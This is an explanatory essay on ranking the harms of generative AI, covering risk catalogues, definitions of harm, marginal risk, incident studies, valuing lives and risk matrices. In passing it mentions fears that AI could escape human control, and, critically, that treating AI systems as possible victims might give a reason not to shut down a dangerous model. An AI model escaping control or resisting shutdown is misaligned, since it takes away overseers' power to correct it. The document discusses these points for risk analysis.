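# Deciding Which Harms of Generative AI to Prioritise

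## Why a list of risks does not say what to do first

Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code, including the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). A chatbot can give false medical advice, a fraudster can clone a voice, and some researchers fear that AI will help someone build a weapon or that it will escape human control. Researchers, companies and governments have written long lists of such risks. Nobody has the staff or money to address every risk at once, and the lists do not establish which should come first.

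Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a headache and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for her. The chatbot answers that it is, but taking the two drugs together raises the chance of serious bleeding. If she bleeds, she suffers a harm, meaning a setback to her life, interests or rights (accounts differ on what qualifies). Before she takes the pill there is only a risk, meaning a possible harm, which is described by its severity and its likelihood. Severity is how bad the harm would be, regardless of how likely it is, so a bleed that puts her in hospital is severe even if it rarely happens. Likelihood here depends on how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer, how often people follow its answers, and how often the two drugs together cause a bleed.

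The numbers in this example are also invented. Of 100,000 people who ask the question, 1,000 get the wrong answer, 500 of those take the pill, and ten bleed. The same chatbot gives 20,000 people the wrong opening hours for their pharmacy, and each of them wastes a trip. Most people would say without much thought that the ten bleeds are worse. That is a normative choice, a decision that facts alone cannot settle because it depends on what ought to matter. Most of the choices in ranking the harms of AI are harder than this one.

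### How people make catalogues, and what they count

*Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) reviewed the literature from 2021 onwards. The search used 29 keywords in three databases and five prompts in an AI-based search engine for papers, and took only the first 25 or 50 hits each time. Screening left 162 papers, and reference lists and later monitoring added 17. Hagendorff read them paragraph by paragraph and created a label for each new argument about how things ought to be. This produced 378 issues in 19 topic areas. Fairness ranked first, followed by safety, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and privacy.

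The 378 issues include opportunities, principles and policy recommendations as well as harms, and one whole topic area consists largely of calls for regulation. The order of the topics reflects how often the literature discusses them, but at one point Hagendorff introduces them "in descending order of importance". Mistaking frequency for importance is easy, and readers of catalogues often do it.

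Researchers at MIT and several partner institutions maintain the AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published classifications of AI risk. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched more than 17,000 documents for these classifications, copied out each risk as originally presented, and sorted the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One person extracted each entry and another coded it. The repository keeps growing, and Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) count 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

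Each entry in the database is an AI risk, which Slattery and colleagues define as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI. The definition does not require an estimate of size or probability, and the database contains neither. The database also does not separate causes, such as a poorly trained model, from the harms that follow. The compilers are open about these limits. They offer a catalogue and do not argue that one entry matters more than another.

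According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the repository's first version, from August 2024, had about 770 entries. The April 2025 update added nine frameworks and about 600 entries. The December 2025 update also added nine frameworks, but only about 200 entries. The most likely reason for the threefold difference is that some authors divide their subject more finely than others.

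### Counting mentions, entries and incidents

How often a risk is mentioned shows only what people write about. If nine papers cite one small experiment and a tenth cites the nine, a reviewer who counts mentions will find ten, even though the evidence is a single experiment. Hagendorff found this pattern in the literature. Many papers repeated that language models could help people create pathogens, but the claim rested on a handful of experiments that, in Hagendorff's view, could not support it. That judgement dates from 2024 and models have advanced a great deal since, so it is no guide to the size of the danger today. Counting repeated mentions as separate evidence is still an error, whatever newer experiments show. Hagendorff also concedes that the choice of search terms affected how large each topic appeared.

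A risk may be rarely mentioned because it is new. When Slattery and colleagues analysed 65 documents in 2025, only 5% mentioned risks from AI systems interacting with one another. That figure reflects when most of the documents appeared, and is weak evidence of how much damage such systems can do.

Counting entries creates a different problem, because one harm can account for several of them. The bleed in the warfarin case fits at least three of the repository's 24 subdomains: false or misleading information, overreliance and unsafe use, and lack of capability or robustness. Ranking risks by their share of entries also gives a different order from ranking them by their share of documents, as these figures from the 2025 analysis show.

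| Subdomain | Share of all entries | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| Compromise of privacy | 5% | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |

Toxic content ranks second of the 24 subdomains by number of entries but joint fourteenth by number of documents. Privacy ranks joint seventh by entries and second by documents. Few people would set a budget by the number of entries when toxic content, which ranges from child abuse material to profanity, has more entries than cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm combined.

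The number of risks in a list, and the share that falls under each heading, depend largely on how the compiler divides them. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorts the risks named in eight government policies and 16 company policies into a taxonomy with four levels. The same material amounts to 4, 16, 45 or 314 risks, depending on which level is counted. "Content safety" is one of the four top-level categories (25%) but contains 17 of the 45 third-level categories (38%). "System and operational risks", another of the top four, contains only six of the 45 (13%).

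Splitting a risk into several entries can make it look either less or more important. Suppose (the figures are invented) that AI-assisted fraud costs its victims £100 million a year and wrong medical advice costs £60 million, so fraud ranks first. If the list then divides fraud into cloned voices, phishing messages, fake invoices and romance scams, at £25 million each, medical advice has the largest single figure, but fraud fills four of the five lines. A manager who goes by the largest figure will now prioritise medical advice, while one who counts lines will prioritise fraud, even though the losses have not changed.

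Incident reports look more solid because they describe real events, but the number of reports also depends on how easily people notice a harm and trace it to an AI system, and on whether they tell others. Slattery and colleagues mention a public database of more than 3,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and the MIT AI Risk Repository lists among its newer sources an analysis by Li and colleagues of 499 publicly reported incidents. A fake video of a politician is made to be noticed, while the hospital that treats the woman's bleed may never learn that she asked a chatbot. Suppose people report every fake video but only one drug-related bleed in a thousand. Then 200 reports of videos would correspond to 200 videos, and two reports of bleeds to 2,000 bleeds. These numbers are invented, and the true reporting rates are unknown. There are also no reports of a catastrophe that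 has never happened, however probable it is.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in the guide to its data, directs readers to the repository for what risks exist, to a separate tracker for reported incidents, and to a survey of experts on which risks matter most.

### What "priority" can mean

People who call a harm a priority may want different things. A scientist may want more research on it, a charity or a company may want to spend money on preventing it, and a lawmaker may want to impose a legal duty on someone. A harm may need one of these responses but not another. Suppose a chatbot fails to warn a user that ibuprofen and warfarin mix badly. Pharmacists already know about this interaction, so it hardly needs more research. Money might help a good deal, if a developer could cheaply connect the chatbot to a reliable list of drug interactions.

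*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) describes the tiers of the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It places heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses and has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. It mainly requires transparency from systems that only talk to people, such as chatbots. The woman may therefore have a right to know that she is talking to a machine, but that right does not reduce the risk from the ibuprofen.

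A legislator could also grant rights and impose duties that apply whatever the level of risk. Orwat and colleagues point out that choosing risk tiers instead is a normative choice, because it accepts some danger to people's rights in the lower tiers for the sake of innovation and lower administrative costs. Legal attention can also be counted separately. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) sorts more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover, among other things. A harm could appear in many of those documents and get hardly any funding, or the reverse.

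### What NIST and ISO leave to the user

Organisations that want a procedure for ranking risks usually turn to general standards. One is ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's guideline for managing risks of every kind, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The user identifies risks, analyses their consequences and likelihood, and compares the results with criteria for what is significant. Because the user also sets those criteria, a hospital that puts patient safety first and a software company that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits could both follow the guideline and rank the warfarin case very differently.

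The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences, and calls for the most urgent attention to the highest risks. Where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it holds that development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. But it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should be ready to bear, and it has no common scale for comparing harms as different as a bleed and a stolen identity. This restraint is reasonable in a document for every industry, but a company that follows the framework can still face the hard decisions about how much risk to accept and how to rank different kinds of harm.

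### The choices behind a ranking

Orwat and colleagues give the fullest account of that hard part. They write about regulation, chiefly about risks to fundamental rights in Europe, but anyone who ranks harms has to make most of the choices they identify.

Setting priorities requires choosing values and interpreting them. Everyone supports privacy, for example, but it can be read in different ways. Read narrowly, it means anonymity or secrecy, which engineers have metrics for. It can also mean control over one's own data, which German constitutional law connects with a person's freedom to develop an identity of their own. Suppose the chatbot company removes the woman's name from her question about warfarin and, without asking her, uses the text to train its next model. This is hardly a problem if privacy means anonymity, but it is one if privacy means control.

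Quantifying risks and combining them into a single score also requires value judgements, even when the score comes from a formula. A score for the chatbot would have to weigh health against privacy and discrimination. This is one of several objections that Orwat and colleagues raise to such scores. Choosing which error to count is also a value judgement. They note that in medicine it is usually worse to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm, while in criminal law it is usually worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A chatbot that warned against every pair of drugs would rarely miss one that causes bleeding, but its users would soon stop reading the warnings.

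Values also conflict. A chatbot that stored the woman's full list of medicines could warn her better, but it would also hold much more information about her. European courts and legislators commonly ask whether a restriction of a right is necessary for a legitimate aim, whether a less intrusive means exists, and whether the restriction is proportionate. Orwat and colleagues hold that human dignity may not be balanced against other values.

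Someone must set an acceptable level of risk. Orwat and colleagues contrast AI with workplace safety, where regulators can draw on data about the dose at which a substance begins to cause illness. No such data exist for infringements of rights, so the threshold is a political decision. The contrast may be too sharp, because regulators can use dose data to predict how many workers will fall ill at a given exposure, but not to decide how many are too many.

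Standardising fixes the earlier choices for everyone. The law presumes that a high-risk system complies if its provider follows the official European standards, so a committee's choice of metric can spread to a whole market. Orwat and colleagues doubt that such committees have the legitimacy to make that choice. A uniform standard can also fail to fit different uses. Fairness between groups may suit hospital management, while a doctor deciding about one patient needs a notion of fairness to individuals.

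Because their subject is rights under European law, Orwat and colleagues say little about some questions that a ranking of generative AI harms cannot avoid: how to act on thin evidence of a very large danger, how to weigh people whom AI harms now against people whom it might harm later, and where a given effort prevents the most harm. With these added, the work falls into a rough order. A person ranking harms has to decide what counts as a harm and to whom, compare harms of different kinds, and judge the evidence for each. They then have to decide whether losses to different people may simply be added up, how much weight to give the future, and what anyone can do. Each step also raises the question of who is entitled to take it. The first decision, before any measuring, is whether the bleed, the wasted trip to the pharmacy and the company's reuse of the woman's question are all harms.

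## Deciding what counts as a harm, and to whom

The bleed is a harm under any definition, and the wasted trip is a small one. The company's reuse of the woman's question is harder to classify, because it didn't affect her health or her money and she may never find out about it. Whether it counts as a harm depends on what a harm is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Four accounts of harm

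The most familiar account defines harm by wellbeing. Something harms a person if it makes their life go worse for them, as injury, grief, fear and lost savings do. Other people define harm by rights, so using someone's data or likeness without consent counts even if it never hurts them. Others count unjust treatment and demeaning portrayal as harms, or damage to things people share, such as courts, elections and reliable news.

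Catalogues usually mix these accounts. Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, sort 14 categories of risk and harm by whether they affect individuals, society or the living environment. They give the example of a company whose hiring software makes racially biased recommendations. Policymakers may see this as a threat to rights and equality, while the company may see it mainly as a threat to its reputation.

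One way to avoid choosing a single account of harm is to consult many ethical theories at once. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, group 66 types of harm into 11 categories and score how directly each category counts as wrong under each of 11 theories. Physical and medical harm averages 2.91 out of 3, while digital and technological harm, which includes surveillance, averages 1.64. These averages depend on which theories are included, so a different set could reverse the order of some categories.

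The accounts disagree in unusual cases. Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a colleague, keeps it on his laptop, and she never learns of it. She has lost nothing if wellbeing depends only on how life feels from the inside, but she has lost something if it also depends on having one's serious wishes respected. On a rights account, he harmed her when he made the picture. Rabenberg's *Harm* describes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view that a harm is a condition so foreign or opposed to a person that it seriously conflicts with their will. The picture arguably fits that description too.

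The stronger case is for including the picture on the list of harms. Someone who defines harm by felt experience can coherently say that the man wronged his colleague without harming her, but that definition makes for a poor list of priorities. There would be less reason to prevent the picture if he hid it well, and a developer could reduce "harm" by helping users conceal what they make. Ranking the picture is a separate problem, because an unfelt harm has no symptoms to measure.

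Suppose that, across thousands of requests, an image generator almost always draws chief executives as white men and cleaners as dark-skinned women. The people in the pictures do not exist, so on the wellbeing account the pictures are harmful only if they make some real person's life worse, for instance by influencing an employer. Such effects may be real, but they are likely to be small for each person and very hard to trace. A rights account is also hard to apply, because it is unclear whose right the developer violated. An account based on demeaning portrayal is easier to apply, because the pattern presents members of a group as suited to certain roles, which is objectionable whether or not anyone can prove a loss. But this account requires a way to tell demeaning pictures from accurate or satirical ones, and reasonable people will disagree about many pictures.

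Damage to institutions raises a problem of double counting. When a lawyer files a document citing cases that a chatbot invented, the client may suffer, and the court wastes time and becomes a little less trustworthy. Someone who cares only about wellbeing can still include the court among those harmed, because people depend on courts. But they should not count a wrongful judgment twice, once as a loss to the person judged and again as damage to the court.

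### Worse off than what?

The wellbeing account needs a point of comparison. The usual choice is the counterfactual account, on which an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it. The chatbot's answer therefore harmed the woman if she would otherwise have avoided ibuprofen, but not if she would have taken the pill anyway.

Whether an act counts as a harm can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a paper that gives a mathematical definition of harm for use in AI, discusses a case in which Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is that she keeps them, she does him no harm. But if she is morally obliged to give them to him, the right comparison is a world in which she does, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, a chatbot that fails to warn a user about warfarin does no harm compared with having no chatbot, but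 does harm compared with a pharmacist who would give the warning. The choice of baseline therefore depends on a view of what developers owe their users.

The counterfactual account has a standard difficulty with harms that would have happened anyway. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) gives the example of two people who independently shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired. The account therefore implies that neither shot harmed him, which most people find absurd.

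The main reply, originally from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that the two shots harm the victim together even though neither does so alone. If nobody had fired, he would have lived. Defenders can exclude irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby, by counting only the smallest group of events whose absence would have left him better off. But if three people fire and any two bullets are enough to kill, this rule oddly counts each pair of shots as harmful but not all three together.

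Neil Feit, a leading defender of the reply, fixes this by allowing harmful groups to combine into larger harmful groups. Carlson and colleagues respond with the case of a man who takes two pills for a headache. Either pill alone would have cured him, but both together also give him heartburn. Each pill harms him, since without it he would have had neither headache nor heartburn. By Feit's rule, the two pills together must therefore harm him overall. But without either pill he would still have the headache, so by the matching rule for benefits they also benefit him overall. Carlson and colleagues think this contradiction defeats Feit's account. They also doubt that any account of this kind will capture the ordinary judgment that each gunman harmed the victim.

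Someone ranking types of harm can leave much of this dispute open. They can count one death from a shooting without deciding how much of it to attribute to each gunman. The dispute is harder to avoid when they are assessing a single product. Suppose two companies release equally good tools for making sexual deepfakes on the same day. If either company had held its tool back, users would have turned to the other's, so each can truthfully say that its release made no difference.

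### Marginal risk

Debates about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often use a version of the counterfactual test. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for assessing such a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. They note, for example, that open language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information is on the public internet.

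Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot on its own establish that open models increase risk.

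Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk low, partly because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They were assessing the models of early 2024, and models have since become far better at finding flaws. For sexual deepfakes, they found considerable marginal risk. People could already make such pictures with Photoshop, but once someone has adapted an open model to depict a particular person, people with no special skill can use it. The models run on ordinary laptops and even phones, so nobody can withdraw them.

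Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh a model's benefits against the risk it adds, and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. A more serious objection is that small increases in risk add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate, but warns that a long series of minor increases could end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning for open-weight models.

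Suppose that 1,000 people a year are victims of sexual deepfakes before any AI image generator exists, and that 20 models then come out one after another, each raising the yearly number by 10%. Each developer compares its model with what is already available and reports a small increase, but after the twentieth release there are about 6,700 victims a year. If a regulator had measured every model against the original 1,000 and refused to let the number double, it would have stopped the eighth model.

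*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the second kind of baseline when it recommends lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. As the best closed models improve, an open model of fixed ability will qualify for lighter checks even though it is as dangerous as before. The framework also acknowledges that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with any baseline.

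Comparison with competitors can also mislead when harms add up. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidents such as bad health advice are likely to increase with the number of users. If one company removes its chatbot's drug warnings because a rival has done so, its users will suffer bleeds that the rival's chatbot would not have caused. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* adds a moral objection. It accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but argues that few people would accept it from someone who puts everybody's life at risk.

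Marginal risk is still the right measure for the narrow question of whether withholding a particular model would prevent any harm. But it is a poor way to judge how much a type of harm matters, because victims suffer just as much when the tools used to harm them were already common.

### Who the reported incidents harmed

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), the largest hand-coded study of generative AI incidents, gives some evidence of who the victims are. The researchers used two public databases whose editors review incidents submitted by people, and selected by hand the 499 cases in which a generative system was at fault. They did not use a third database, run by the OECD, because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

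Two researchers trained together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each case they recorded the kind of output, up to two affected parties, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, their slides on the study, Li and Bickersteth give the example of a Colorado lawyer who cited cases invented by a chatbot. They coded the failures as hallucination and improper use, and the harms as damage to reputation and to civil liberties. The affected parties were the lawyer and the client, who had not used the chatbot.

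Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system, or a community or society at large. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 cases. The most common group of harms, with 178 cases, was what the researchers call autonomy harms, mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over creative work or one's own likeness. The victim was the user in only one of these cases. Sexualisation accounted for 46 cases and stereotyping for 12. Only nine cases involved physical harm.

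By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, had found that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. That is plausible, since a deepfake is usually aimed at someone else, but the earlier study also used language models to code the incidents, which may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues' rule for cases with more than two harms may have contributed as well. They kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the party harmed, which favours harms to society over harms to a single user.

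The databases also miss many harms, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Both define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months rarely enter them. If the woman gradually stops checking anything with her pharmacist, there is no single event for a journalist to report. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about harms that consist of a pattern of repetitions and omissions, possibly over several sessions. Companies also have little reason to publish faults they find in testing, and students and employees may hide their use of AI.

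Some of the missing harms, such as dependence on chatbots and loss of critical thinking, would fall mainly on users, so the true share of harm to non-users could be well below what the study found. Even so, the cases show that warnings and consent forms for users cannot protect a large class of victims.

### Animals and AI systems

In one of the 499 incidents, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. The researchers could not tell whether the decision was mistaken, so they followed their rule of assuming the worst and coded it as a serious harm to the user. They could not code a harm to the dog because they define harmed parties as human. Khan and Prithula include a much wider range of possible victims, such as animals, plants, ecosystems, institutions, the dead, and artificial or synthetic lifeforms, though listing something as a victim does not establish that it is one.

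The argument for counting animals is that they can suffer and lose years of life, as people can. If a dog dies when it would otherwise have recovered, the counterfactual comparison shows a loss just as it would for the dog's owner, and the dog's pain is no less severe because it belongs to another species. Some philosophers object that only beings who can owe duties to others have moral claims of their own, but this is hard to accept because it would also exclude babies. A better, practical objection is that a health regulator or a company may have a mandate to protect people and no competence to judge the losses of animals. Many people also hold that human interests come first. That is a reason to give animals less weight, but giving them none needs a further argument.

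It is uncertain whether AI systems can be harmed at all. People who would count them argue that suffering should matter whether a brain or a computer produces it. They add that wrongly ignoring it could be an enormous mistake, because companies run so many copies of each model. However, there is no agreed test for whether a model feels anything. A model's own statements about its feelings are weak evidence, since it learned to write from text by people who have feelings. It is also unclear whether the possible victim would be the model, each running copy or each conversation. Counting AI systems could also draw effort away from people who certainly suffer, or give developers a reason not to shut down a dangerous model.

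Deciding what counts as a harm, and to whom, can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year wrong medical advice seriously injures 100 people, at 50 points of harm each. Wrong veterinary advice kills 2,000 pets, and each owner's grief counts as one point. Users also abuse AI models in a million conversations. If only harms to people count, medical advice ranks first with 5,000 points and veterinary advice second with 2,000. Someone who also counts animals adds three points for each pet's death, which raises veterinary advice to 8,000 and puts it first. Someone who counts AI systems as well thinks there is a 1% chance that the models can suffer, in which case each abusive conversation is worth one point. Multiplying the million points by that chance gives 10,000, so abuse of AI models ranks first and medical advice last.

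| Harm | People only | People and animals | People, animals and AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong veterinary advice | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Abuse of AI models | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Each column has a different harm at the top. The result for animals depends on how much a pet's death counts, and medical advice stays first if the figure is below one and a half points. The result for AI systems depends on the 1% chance. If the chance is 0.1% instead, abuse of models falls from first place to last, and nobody can yet show which figure is closer to the truth.

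## Comparing the severity of unlike harms

In the example of medical and veterinary advice, a serious injury counted for 50 points and a pet owner's grief for one. If an injury had counted for only 15, veterinary advice would have ranked first even for someone who cared only about people. The ranking therefore depends on how the points are set, and it is hard to say how many a bleed, a stolen identity or a faked sexual picture should get.

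An analyst has roughly four options. They can convert every harm into a common unit, such as money or years of healthy life. They can sort harms into levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They can rank harms by severity without saying how much worse one is than another, or refuse to compare some harms. The later options require fewer assumptions but support fewer conclusions.

### Money and years of life

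Governments already put a price on preventing deaths, usually with a figure called the value of a statistical life. In a 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the Consumer Product Safety Commission describes it as what a person would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people each face a one in 100,000 chance of death, and each would pay $142 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. That total matches the current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. The value of a statistical life does not measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

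Putting a dollar value on each death makes unlike harms easy to compare. If AI-assisted fraud costs its victims $100 million a year and wrong medical advice kills ten people (both numbers are invented), the deaths count as $142 million, at $14.2 million each, and rank first.

However, the unit depends on value judgements. In 2024 the Commission issued guidance under which some of its calculations would value a child's life at about $26 million, twice the value of an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. The evidence came from only four studies, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, and the value assigned to a person's life would have halved when they turned 18. The Commission also worried that it would appear to be inflating the benefits of its own rules. These are good reasons to distrust that multiplier, but using a single value for everybody is also a value judgement,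 since it counts a death at 80 the same as a death at eight.

The alternative is to value each year of life. Solum (2026), in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, posts the abstract of a forthcoming paper by the economist Kip Viscusi, who estimates the value of a year at $600,000 to $800,000, with a 3% interest rate that makes later years count for less. Suppose that a companion chatbot (one designed to act as a friend or partner) drives ten young people to suicide, each with 60 years left, and that wrong drug advice kills 20 older people, each with ten years left. If every death is valued at $14.2 million, the drug advice ranks first, with a total of $284 million against $142 million for the chatbot. If each year is valued at $700,000 instead, with the 3% rate applied, each young person's death comes to about $19.4 million and each older person's to about $6 million. The chatbot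 then ranks first, with a total of about $194 million against $119 million for the drug advice.

Health economists also adjust the years for health, often by giving each condition a weight between zero, for full health, and one, for a state as bad as death. Two years of depression with a weight of 0.3 then count as 0.6 of a lost year. This puts illness and pain in the same unit as death, whereas the amount spent on treatment is a poor way to compare them. If a woman becomes depressed because her colleagues are passing round a faked sexual picture of her, this method counts her depression, but it counts no harm if the picture stays hidden.

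An economist could instead ask her how much she would pay to prevent the picture from existing, but her answer would depend partly on what she could afford. According to the Commission's notice, estimates of the value of a statistical life vary largely with income, the type of risk and the labour market.

### The UN test and HUDERIA

Human rights bodies usually assess the dimensions of severity separately. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, tell companies to judge the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether it can be remedied. An impact can be remedied if the victims can be returned to a position at least as good as before. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should start with the most severe impacts and those that would become irreversible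 if it delayed.

A count of victims does not show whether a harm can be remedied. People can change a stolen password, but not their face or fingerprints. Sexual deepfakes are also hard to remedy, because copies survive after the original website deletes the picture.

The test is harder to use when its criteria conflict. The 20,000 wasted trips to the pharmacy have a wide scope but a tiny scale. A deepfake of a schoolgirl affects one person, but gravely and perhaps permanently. Almost everyone would put the deepfake first, so scale and remedy must count for more than scope here. The test doesn't specify how much more, so users have to decide that themselves before they can compare the deepfake with ten bleeds that a hospital can treat.

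The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has guidance of this kind for AI, called HUDERIA. It is a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA* web page lists scale, scope, probability and reversibility as the concepts the method builds on. The UK's Alan Turing Institute prepared the original proposal, and the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024. The guidance is not legally binding, and states may use all or part of it.

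According to the OECD, an assessment starts with preliminary scoping and an analysis of risk factors. The assessors then consult the people affected, examine the impacts in detail, plan how to reduce them, and repeat the process as the system or its surroundings change. Consultation can change a judgement of severity. For example, a hospital buying a chatbot might assume that patients mainly fear wrong answers, then learn that some are more afraid of relatives discovering an HIV diagnosis.

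HUDERIA's list includes probability, which the UN test of severity leaves out. A final ranking needs both severity and probability, but some ways of combining them are bad.

### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with levels of one along each side and a colour or rating in each cell. Matrices are popular because people can fill them in quickly and without exact figures. But in 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a review of the literature that followed, summarises Cox as finding that matrices can become "even worse than random".

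A small grid shows how. It expresses severity as a fraction of the worst possible loss, so that severity and probability both run from zero to one, and divides each scale at one half. A risk is "high" if it is in the upper half of both scales, "medium" if it is in the upper half of only one, and "low" otherwise. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. The figures in this table are invented.

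| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Wrong drug advice | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Leak of all medical records | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

The drug advice has the lowest rating, although its expected harm is four times that of either of the other risks. Each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75. Among such risks, every one rated "medium" has less expected harm than every one rated "low". Someone who used the matrix to choose the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

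Risk matrices work poorly when likely harms tend to be mild and grave harms tend to be rare. This plausibly describes generative AI, which makes many small mistakes and might occasionally contribute to a disaster. Matrices work better when the most likely harms are also the worst. Cox's result does not show that every matrix is unreliable, but someone who has only the colours cannot tell whether theirs is.

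### Putting harms in order without measuring the gaps

If the numbers behind the levels are unreliable, an analyst might use only the order of the levels, as Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics*. People who label incidents may agree that losing money is worse than a minor inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, but disagree about whether the two gaps in severity are equal. Vei and colleagues also cite evidence that curators of a public incident database often give the same incident different severity ratings.

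The researchers tested their method on 816 annotations from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents. Experts had labelled each incident with the type of harm and the group affected, such as users, workers, investors or vulnerable groups. The analyst ranks the nine groups by the severity of the harm that AI can do to them. For each type of harm, the analyst then works out what share of the annotations falls on each group, plots the running total of those shares against the ranks, and measures the area under the curve. The result lies between zero and one, and is higher when a harm falls mostly on groups near the top of the ranking. Political and physical harms scored highest. The order of the harms remained stable when they changed the ranking of the groups or added errors to the annotations.

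Vei and colleagues say that this measure depends only on the order of severity, not on the distances. However, the area equals the average rank minus one half, all divided by the number of groups, and averaging ranks treats every step as the same size. Suppose three groups have ranks 1, 2 and 3. One harm always falls on the middle group, while another falls half the time on the lowest and half the time on the highest. Both have an average rank of 2, so they tie. But the true severities could be different and still have the same order. If they are 1, 2 and 10, the second harm is much worse, with an average of 5.5 against 2. If they are 1, 9 and 10, the first is worse, with 9 against 5.5.

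Ranking the levels of severity is enough to settle some comparisons. If one harm is at least as likely as another to reach each level, and more likely to reach some of them, it is worse no matter how far apart the levels are. In other cases, the analyst has to assume something about the distances between levels, and it is better to state that assumption.

A more basic weakness of AI Harmonics is that it assigns ranks to groups of people rather than to what happened to them. A user's death and a user's bruise both count as physical harm to a user. The method can therefore show whether a type of harm affects the groups the analyst is worried about, but it is a poor guide to how severe that harm is.

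### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate the severity of all 24 subdomains in the MIT repository. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had at least two years' experience in a relevant role or at least three substantial contributions to AI risk research. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

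The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how much harm they expected over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, without adding safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

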